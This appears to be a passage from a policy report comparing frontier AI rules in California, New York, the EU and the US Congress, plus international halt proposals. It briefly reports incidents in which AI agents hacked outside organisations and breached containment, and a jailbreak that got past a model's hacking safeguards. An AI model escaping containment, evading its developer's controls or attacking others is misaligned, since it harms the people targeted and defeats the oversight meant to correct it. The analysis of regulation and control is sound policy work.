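Large developers must also send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries cover models the public never sees, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. But the summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly report on incidents with the companies' names removed, so outsiders will learn roughly how many incidents developers reported but not which models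 were involved.

### The clause New York removed

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of damage.

Governor Kathy Hochul sought the change and signed the bill on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Eight days before she signed the bill, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered too burdensome. Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and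 the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| | Bill as passed in June 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing costs | More than 10^26 operations |
| Companies with the most duties | Defined by what they spend on training | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Barred | Not barred |
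| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that lawmakers replaced much of the New York bill's original text with language from California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the lower penalty.

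Hochul's objection has some merit. Courts have long decided what counts as an unreasonable risk in negligence cases, but almost none of those cases involve frontier models. A developer could not have known in advance whether, for example, refusing 91.5% of dangerous requests was enough. But lawmakers could have made the clause more specific instead of deleting it. They could have listed test results that count as unreasonable unless the developer shows otherwise, or told a regulator to write such a list. The amended law gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, but without the original clause, the department probably could not use this power to keep a model off the market.

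Illinois has since passed a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### How the EU's Code lets companies set the threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold as posing a systemic risk. Companies that offer such models in the EU must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents.

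The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies a detailed way to comply. Independent experts led the drafting of its safety chapter, which requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI dropped the last of these from its own list in 2025. Signatories must also look for other risks, such as threats to fundamental rights.

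The Code doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. Instead, a company works through these steps:

1. For each of the four risks, it defines measurable tiers, mainly in terms of what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any its model has reached.
2. It decides which levels of risk are acceptable, leaves a safety margin, and justifies its choices.
3. It tests the model and estimates the risk that remains after safeguards.
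4. It decides whether to go ahead with development, release and use.

If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must reduce it before proceeding. It can add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model, or withdraw one already on sale. It must then reassess the risk. The commitment's text, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, explicitly includes a decision on whether to continue development.

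This is the most complete trigger in the three laws, and it includes an exit condition, but the company sets the threshold. Anthropic signed the Code in 2025 and remained a signatory after it gave up its promise to pause. Those positions are compatible mainly because a company that doesn't want to stop can define more risk as acceptable. The Commission's AI Office can question that definition, since signatories must send it their frameworks and, before releasing a model, a detailed report on the model's risks. Frameworks get less scrutiny in California, but the value of the AI Office's scrutiny depends on whether it is willing to tell a company that its criteria are too lax.

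Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, according to Tech Policy Press. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. The Act still binds Meta, which has to show in some other way that it complies.

### What the Commission can do, and what it has done

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model with the help of independent experts, and require a company to reduce a risk. At a September briefing, a spokesman said it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3%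 is €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for one violation.

Withdrawal and recall apply only to the EU market. The Commission could keep a model away from European customers, but it couldn't stop the developer from training the next one in California or selling the current one in the United States. A company might still fix the problem everywhere to avoid losing European revenue.

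So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Commission wants details of every case in which a model breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies changed afterwards.

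It isn't clear that the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers cited by Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, argue that this exemption covers the tests. The exemption seems most likely to apply to the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved. The Commission can reply that a company must control risks during development to sell a safe model later, and that the Code also covers development. But if the lawyers are right, the EU's rules have a large gap that includes the worst known incident.

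The AI Office's limited capacity is another problem. Of its 140 staff, 40 worked on AI safety in the months before enforcement began, according to Pisonero Hernández. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter that urges the EU to go beyond requesting information and to evaluate models and, if necessary, fine companies and remove models from the market. The signatories also want the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies claim about their computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations. They have a point, since a regulator can't make much use of its power to recall models if it can't tell which ones are dangerous.

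### One dangerous model under all three laws

Suppose a Californian company with $10 billion in revenue has trained a model using 2 × 10^26 operations and signed the EU's Code. It plans to release the model in the United States and the EU on March 15, 2027. On February 1, its testers find that the model gives people with basic laboratory training serious help in making a biological weapon. The company does not yet have adequate safeguards, and nobody has been hurt.

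| Law | What the company must do | By when | Must it hold the model back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Apply its own framework; publish a summary of the risk assessment; tell the state about any assessment of the risk from internal use | Summary by the day of release; internal-use assessment in the next regular submission | Only if its framework requires it |
| New York | Much the same, with the Department of Financial Services in charge | Summary by the day of release | Only if its framework requires it |
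| EU | Compare the risk with its own criteria; if it fails, reduce the risk and assess it again; send the AI Office a report on the model | Before going further with the model; report before release in the EU | Yes, until the risk meets its criteria |

New York's original bill would have required the company to withhold the model for as long as the risk was unreasonable. Releasing it without safeguards would probably have broken the law, even if the company's framework allowed it.

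The discovery itself does not count as an incident in any of the three places, so no incident-reporting deadline starts on February 1. If the company sent its last quarterly summary to California on January 31, the next might not arrive until the end of April, six weeks after the planned release. The public summary would come out earlier, but possibly on the same day as the model. The AI Office would hear before the European release, though not necessarily long before.

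Small changes to the example would change the legal outcome. If training took only 5 × 10^25 operations, California's and New York's rules for frontier models would not apply, but the EU's would. If the company kept the model for internal use, California would still require the company to follow its own framework, while the EU's exemption for research might apply. If it released the model only in the United States, the AI Office could not stop the release.

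Lawmakers could close part of this gap by requiring a developer to notify a regulator within, say, 72 hours of finding that a model has reached one of the developer's own danger thresholds. This would add little work, because large developers already run the tests. But it would give them a reason to test less or set higher thresholds, so the law would need to specify a minimum set of tests and how often to run them.

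## The 2026 suspension of two Claude models and the bills in Congress

Unlike the EU, the United States has no federal law that lets the government recall a dangerous AI model, but in June 2026 it used an export law to take two models off the market. On June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most advanced models at the time. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

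### An export order without a published reason

Export controls usually restrict the sale of weapons, chips and technical knowledge to other countries. American law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so an export order can restrict what a company shares with a foreign engineer in San Francisco.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order. According to Cyber Security News, it relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that a product will end up with foreign military intelligence. The department had never used the 2018 power against an AI model on general sale.

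The order gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak that got past Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. The company reviewed a demonstration where the jailbreak helped find a few minor, known software flaws. Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws without any jailbreak. It added that the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and that no tester had found a jailbreak that worked broadly.

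Others have given different accounts of the reason. Representative Ted Lieu said the Commerce Department had restricted the models because their hacking capabilities were so advanced (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) points out that the restrictions came after the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The reason affects what should have happened next, because Anthropic could have fixed a single jailbreak and asked to resume, but no repair to the safeguards would have removed the models' underlying ability.

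The suspension ended on June 30, when Lutnick told Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, in another letter that exports of the models no longer needed a licence (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Customers began to regain access on July 1 (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026). Zafar writes that the department "never explained" the controls.

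A legal standard therefore existed before June, but it was hardly a trigger. It made the Commerce Department the judge and a licence requirement the response, but didn't specify what to measure in an AI model, how much risk was unacceptable, or what a company had to do to get the restriction lifted. President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models ten days earlier, but it only asked companies to let the government measure their models' hacking skills, with access up to 30 days before release. These reviews were voluntary (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), so a bad result could not by itself oblige anyone to stop.

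Anthropic also had little chance of a quick appeal. Companies can normally ask a federal court to overturn an agency's order as arbitrary, but the 2018 act exempts decisions made under it from most of that review.

### Four bills that would write the conditions down

Members of Congress have since proposed several bills that would give the government this kind of power openly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower and would give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security.

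| Bill | Condition for blocking or slowing | Who decides | Evidence | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A dangerous model; the July text defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk" | The new Commerce regulator | Assessments by licensed private organisations | Revised by Rep. Lori Trahan; no formal Republican co-sponsor |
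| MONITOR Act | The model lacks the approval it needs for release | The new Commerce regulator | Checks by independent organisations | Announced by Sen. Adam Schiff on December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | "Serious and immediate danger" in an emergency; otherwise, an unacceptably dangerous model | The Commerce Secretary | Tests by government evaluators inside the company | Discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican |
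| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident, such as loss of control or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | The Department of Homeland Security | The incident itself, plus records the company must keep | Introduced on July 23; not passed |

None of the four bills is law. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to start again. Their prospects looked poor in September, when *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of those 11 had reached the House floor. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) described three more proposals in the Senate, including Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, that senators didn't expect to advance.

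In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a 269-page draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. A Senate draft reported in September would also override state laws, while giving the federal government power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By contrast, Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three bills they compare would override stronger state laws.

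The July version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses most of California's definition of catastrophic risk, including its figures of 50 people killed or seriously injured and $1 billion of damage. But it covers risks from developing and storing a model as well as from releasing it, and it excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A developer would have to report the theft of model weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, which California doesn't require.

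Under the bill, a developer has made a model safe enough if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $10 billion of benefits a year and could cause a disaster costing $500 billion. It passes if the yearly chance of the disaster is below 2%. A model five times as useful would pass with a chance of up to 10%. This test is defensible for ordinary products, but here the benefits would go mostly to the developer and its customers, while the disaster could fall on anyone. Also, nobody can estimate the chance of such a disaster to within a few percentage points.

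Private organisations licensed by the government would assess the largest developers. An organisation could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be unsafe, unless it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This gives assessors a good reason to be strict, which partly addresses the worry that they will go easy on the companies they inspect.

The regulator gets much less attention in the bill. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the bill provides for the official who would run the system, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, in only one line of its definitions. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, also criticised the July version for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. Hashim and colleagues call the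 revised bill the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

Schiff's **MONITOR** bill would require a licence for each advanced model before release. The developer would have to show that its model is safe enough, whereas under an emergency power the government has to find a reason to act. Licensing therefore catches more unanticipated dangers. But it also lets a regulator stop a model by doing nothing, so an official who disliked a company could block its model without even sending a letter like Lutnick's. Requiring regulators to decide by a deadline and give written reasons for any refusal would remove much of the temptation to do this.

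Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced their "kill switch" bill days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, could choose a response to fit the threat, from limiting a model's capabilities to a complete shutdown. A range of responses is more sensible than an on-off switch, because hospitals or power companies might depend on the model by then.

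The bill's trigger thresholds are much lower than FRONTIER's, but TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* describes them as measuring damage that has already happened. Only the loss-of-control condition could allow an order before anyone was harmed. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* describes the power as applying when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm. It is therefore unclear whether the bill would have covered the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never meant to release that model.

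A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, that is about 15% of daily revenue, so defying the order might still be profitable for a while. Even so, the penalty is far stronger than California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

### A limit on how fast capabilities grow

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the four that directly addresses the pace of development. Under the draft, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests frontier models, could tell developers to state and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or bounds on development inputs such as computing power. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

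This would turn pacing from a voluntary promise into a legal duty. It could support either a cap on research compute or a true speed limit, and it would cover models that companies keep for internal use, where much of the acceleration is likely to happen first. The other bills mostly govern whether people may use a model that already exists, so even a strict release licence wouldn't stop a company from using an unreleased model to build a stronger one.

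But a limit on growth is hard to enforce over short periods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that CAISI allows 16 points of growth a year on a capability index, and that each score is accurate to within 3 points. If the errors are independent, the difference between two scores is accurate to within about 4.2 points (3 × √2). That error is tolerable over a year, but over three months the limit is only 4 points, which is smaller than the error. CAISI would have to wait longer to be confident that a company had broken the limit, and by then the company would have the stronger model. Auditors can count chips much more accurately, so the power to limit inputs may be more useful, even though it restricts progress less directly.

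The wording also doesn't specify who sets the limits. If companies set their own and CAISI only enforces them, a company could comply by choosing a generous limit, as it can under California's rule. To prevent this, CAISI would need the power to reject limits that are too high. "Meaningful" oversight also needs a definition, because a researcher who approves 1,000 AI-designed experiments in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each.

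The bill's biggest problem is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028. A capability that doubled every four months would grow about 23-fold in that time. A simple temporary limit on research compute, which Congress could write into the bill, would cover those 18 months better than emergency orders alone.

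The sponsors promise "strong government oversight and due process" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The details of an appeal will matter a great deal for the emergency power, because that power starts before the government has set the safety standards that would otherwise constrain it. Unless a bill excludes them, the ordinary rules for challenging agencies in court would apply to orders made under the power, which would already be an improvement on the export-control route.

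### The White House Accord and the companies' own proposals

While Congress debates, the administration is relying on voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

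The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards. Until the standards arrive, they could usefully check each company against its own policy, but not against a common standard. The deadlines don't set a level of danger at which a company must stop, and they don't give the auditors the power to stop it. An audit could still provide the evidence for a later trigger, especially if the government sees the results.

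Whether such arrangements are still voluntary after June is also debatable. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR's licensing system as formalising the administration's current approach. A company deciding whether to refuse a review knows that the Commerce Department has already disabled a rival's models with a letter, and may cooperate partly for that reason. That pressure makes the voluntary system more effective, but it comes from a power whose limits nobody has published.

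Anthropic and OpenAI have both proposed federal systems. OpenAI's blueprint appeared in June, the day after the executive order. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises the blueprint's three proposals: copy recent state laws into federal law and then override the states, strengthen CAISI, and prepare the country's computing infrastructure, biodefence and cybersecurity for AI. CAISI would evaluate frontier models and measure recursive self-improvement. This would be useful, though METR's wide range of estimates for Anthropic suggests that CAISI would struggle to do it precisely. None of the three proposals, as summarised, includes a power to block a model, and the state laws they build on contain no general power to do so.

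Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers by October. The bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The companies could pay these evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

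Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics called the proposal autocratic because it would let technology companies dictate acceptable body counts and put a price on human life. This is unfair as an objection to numbers in general, since California's legislature chose the same two figures and any threshold for harm excludes some smaller harm. The word "only" deserves more criticism, because using a number to decide when a company must report a danger is very different from using one to forbid the government to act on anything less.

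The word "imminent" tightens the limit further. In September, Amodei warned of a large-scale attack by AI agents that might have been 6 to 12 months away, which makes it foreseeable but probably not imminent. So the government might have been unable to use Anthropic's draft against the danger that Amodei gives as a reason for slowing down. His November principles are broader, since they would let the government block training as well as release when safeguards fall behind.

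### Fixed lists and discretion

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft lean towards a fixed list of dangers. FRONTIER's sponsors describe the Under Secretary's rulemaking power as "narrow" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act leaves more to officials, and Jacobs presents it as a law "built to adapt as the technology changes".

A list of triggers tells a company what to test for and lets a court decide whether an official has gone beyond it. It also protects companies that have quarrelled with the government. But lists go out of date quickly, and FRONTIER's attempt to prevent this is flawed. Its July text uses California's threshold of 10^26 operations, which would probably miss most of the Claude models released in 2026. The Under Secretary must review the threshold at least every two years, taking better algorithms into account, but may only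 raise it, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

Discretion would solve that problem. It would also let officials act on secret intelligence or on a kind of danger that nobody had listed. The government may have had such a reason in June. A skilled attacker might use a jailbreak to find serious flaws even if a demonstration of it found only a few minor ones, and officials may have known more than they showed Anthropic. Acting first and investigating afterwards can be reasonable when a model is already available to millions of people.

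The timing of the Pentagon's label doesn't show that the suspension was retaliation, but without published reasons, neither Anthropic nor the public can rule it out. The order was also a poor fit for the apparent danger. It cut off a Canadian engineer at Anthropic who might have been helping to fix the jailbreak, while its terms let an American criminal keep using the model. Anthropic closed that gap itself by disabling the models for everyone.

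The proposed conditions lead to quite different answers when applied to the June case. The answers below assume that Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is complete.

| Proposal | Would its conditions have allowed the June suspension? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Almost certainly not; a few minor, known flaws don't amount to an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not; there was no known loss of control or large harm |
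| FRONTIER Act, July text | Probably not, if a block needed a catastrophic risk |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Possibly; it depends on how courts read "serious and immediate danger" |
| MONITOR Act | The main decision would have come before the launch, when the government was already helping to test the safeguards |

The FRONTIER bill shows why precise wording helps. It excludes the risk from information that people can get elsewhere in much the same form, unless the other source is another AI model. Anthropic had no such rule to argue from in June. Under this one, its point that people already knew about the flaws might have counted, but its point that rival models could find the same flaws would not have.

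If Anthropic's account is right, the suspension was a mistake that most of these proposals would have prevented. But most of them would have had difficulty stopping the Hugging Face attack a few weeks later, in which the model was internal and the damage was small. Conditions strict enough to prevent arbitrary orders will often rule out acting on an early warning.

One way to reduce this conflict is to require more evidence for a long suspension than for a short one. The government could suspend a model for 14 days if it reasonably suspected one of the listed dangers, or a new danger of similar severity. It would have to give the company its reasons at once and show any secret evidence to a judge cleared to see it. To extend the suspension, it would have to persuade that judge that the danger was real and specify what the company had to fix. Officials could still act before they had proof,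 and a false alarm would keep a model offline for only two weeks. Under such a rule, the June order could have begun on the evidence of a jailbreak, but Lutnick would have had to justify it by June 26 or let the models return four days earlier than they did.

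## Proposals for an international halt

A suspension ordered by the US government has no force in China, so people who want a long halt usually propose a treaty. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its warnings about human extinction. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years if only the two countries paused.

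### What the MIRI draft forbids

The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It treats limits on what models can do as preferable, but limits computing power instead because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 operations | Banned |
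| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Any training between 10^22 operations and the relevant ban | – | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing, on site |
| Training below 10^22 operations | – | Free |
| Connecting AI chips | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

The ban would apply to training runs starting at 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold and a tenth of the EU's. It would have blocked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for work such as medical AI and self-driving cars.

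The chip limit makes the training limits enforceable. An H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Those 16 chips would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. But ten groups with 16 chips each, secretly working together, could reach 10^24 in about ten weeks, so governments would also have to watch chip sales for signs of somebody assembling a larger cluster.

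Like the thresholds in existing laws, these limits lose their effect as algorithms improve. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a model trained at the draft's limit just over four years from now would match today's 10^26-operation models. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing power needed about sevenfold.

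The draft therefore bans doing, teaching or publishing research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, so this monitoring might work for them, but a few people with a new idea and ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

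The draft also relies on a judgment from August 2025 that existing models couldn't do much to advance AI research, so inspectors could concentrate on training. METR's finding that AI has helped to speed up Anthropic's progress makes that judgment doubtful. If the permitted models can help to design better ones, inspectors would also have to check what people use them for, which is far more intrusive. Scher and colleagues had given this as a reason not to wait.

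### Who could change the limits and order inspections

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would run the treaty. Other countries could suggest amendments but would have no vote unless they joined the council. The head of the technical body could change a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both council members approved it.

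Suppose somebody leaks a training method that is three times as efficient, and the technical body responds by cutting the limit to about 3 × 10^23 operations. If China or the United States objects, the limit returns to 10^24 a month later, even though the method is still in circulation. The treaty is much firmer than a company policy because neither country could permanently loosen a limit alone, but either could prevent a permanent tightening.

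The council's consensus rule causes a more serious problem for inspections, because it would let the United States or China veto an inspection of its own site. The two countries would watch each other with satellites and spies, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Any party could also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours, but the whole council would have to approve it.

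An accused country that vetoed a challenge inspection would look suspicious, and the draft would let other countries respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the facilities. They would have to state publicly what would end the action. Still, an inspection would be a better way to settle a suspicion than an air strike. The accused country should lose its veto, and the draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections per country per year would restrain a rival that wanted to abuse the process.

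A country could leave after giving 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters first. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could still attack its facilities.

### Why start from a ban

Most of the company policies described earlier let development continue until a test shows danger. A ban reverses the burden of proof, so development stays stopped until someone shows that it is safe. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear. If assessors could confidently judge only 30 of 100 proposed models, the other 70 would go ahead under an ordinary trigger but not under a ban.

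Scher and colleagues start with a ban because tests may not reveal a dangerous capability in time, and because a dangerous model is much harder to control once it exists. Delay would also let chips spread and give governments time to build secret facilities. The sudden jump in OpenAI's results on the UK institute's test network supports the concern about late warning, because it left little time to negotiate a treaty.

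But a ban makes some of the evidence for lifting it harder to obtain. Researchers could study existing models for years and still not know whether their methods would work on more capable ones, which nobody would be allowed to train. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions for resuming:

- alignment researchers have solved relevant problems successfully for years;
- experts agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work;
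- strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous models;
- a cautious, globally monitored project exists to carry out the development.

World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power, but the treaty's articles contain no such conditions. The treaty has unlimited duration, and in practice it would end when the United States and China both agreed to end it.

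### Plan A's moving ceiling

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario built around a proposal it calls Plan A, in July 2026. Plan A also begins with a US–China agreement and a stop to training, but the first stop is temporary. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) as a "wish list" in which America makes only good choices. The plan has four main stages:

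1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of AI chips and locate about 98.5% of those that already exist.
2. They put the chips in data centres that both can inspect, and pause training while they negotiate the rules.
3. Companies resume training under a limit on capabilities, which both countries raise at the same rate.
4. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the most gifted humans. They spend roughly ten years using those AIs, under heavy guard, to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

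The paper's main argument against a simple halt, which it calls Plan S, is that treaties don't last. The START treaties on nuclear weapons held for about three decades, while the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. An agreement with a 5% chance of collapsing each year would have about a 60% chance of surviving for ten years and a 21% chance of surviving for thirty. According to the paper, even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse within about a decade. The race would then resume, perhaps in worse conditions.

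This is a good argument against a halt with no plan for using the time. It is a weaker argument for Plan A, which also needs a treaty to survive for about ten years. If Plan A collapsed halfway, the world would have far more capable AI and many more chips than if a full halt collapsed. *Additional research for Plan A* mentions a critic, Tom Davidson, who compares the extra chips to "dry tinder".

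*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes the plan's proposal for "mutually assured compute destruction". China would build its new data centres in Canada and America would build its own in Mongolia, each within easy reach of the other's forces. If the deal collapsed, each country would supposedly destroy its own chips to stop its rival from seizing them. The idea is clever, but it requires both governments to put their most valuable infrastructure where their main rival could capture it.

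The paper says that Plan S is better if the deal is stable and more capable AI wouldn't help much with safety. That seems the right way to frame the choice. If researchers could learn most of what they need from current models, allowing more capable ones would add risk for little gain.

Plan A would also make nearly all AI research public, apart from model weights and some data. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* gives a very rough estimate that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects, compared with 14% if researchers and auditors stayed sealed inside the data centres. The plan accepts this leakage because it treats bad regulation as a bigger concern than secret projects. Publishing the research would let outside experts look for mistakes in the safety arguments before the two governments raised the ceiling.

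### Keeping everyone a set time from danger

A proposal from September 2026 would permit only those AI models from which a skilled, well-funded team would still need two to three years to reach a dangerous capability, defined as either improving AI without human help or enabling attacks with biological weapons. It applies the idea of breakout time from the Iran nuclear deal, which limited the country's nuclear programme so that Iran would always be at least a year away from a bomb. The two-to-three-year requirement is meant to leave at least one year even if the estimate is badly wrong.

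A two-year safety margin is demanding. The formula in the first section puts the permitted level of capability at 1/64 of the dangerous one (2^(−24/4)) if capabilities double every four months. If strict limits on chips stretched the doubling time to a year, the permitted level would rise to a quarter of the dangerous one. Negotiators could therefore allow more capable models if they also allowed fewer chips.

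The proposal estimates that fully automated AI research is only one to two years away at the current pace. A two-year breakout time would therefore require countries to give up something they already have, and the proposal calls for starting with the destruction of the weights of models such as GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Nobody could destroy every copy of an open-weight model, because anyone can download one, and the proposal estimates that these models are six to eight months behind.

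The permitted level could also fall later, for instance if somebody leaked a better algorithm, which is an advantage over a fixed limit. But the judge would have to forecast how quickly a hypothetical team could work, whereas inspectors in Iran could weigh uranium and count centrifuges. If the forecast were as uncertain as METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, an intended two-year gap could turn out to be less than one year.

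### Who would certify that it is safe to resume

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, introduced earlier, has the clearest exit conditions of the four proposals, but no judge.

| Proposal | What would allow more capable AI | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Suggestions only, such as a long record of success in alignment research | The United States and China, which must both agree |
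| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in" | Nobody named |
| Plan A | A good enough argument that the next level is safe | The United States and China, with public scrutiny |
| Breakout time | A longer estimated time to danger | An unspecified authority |

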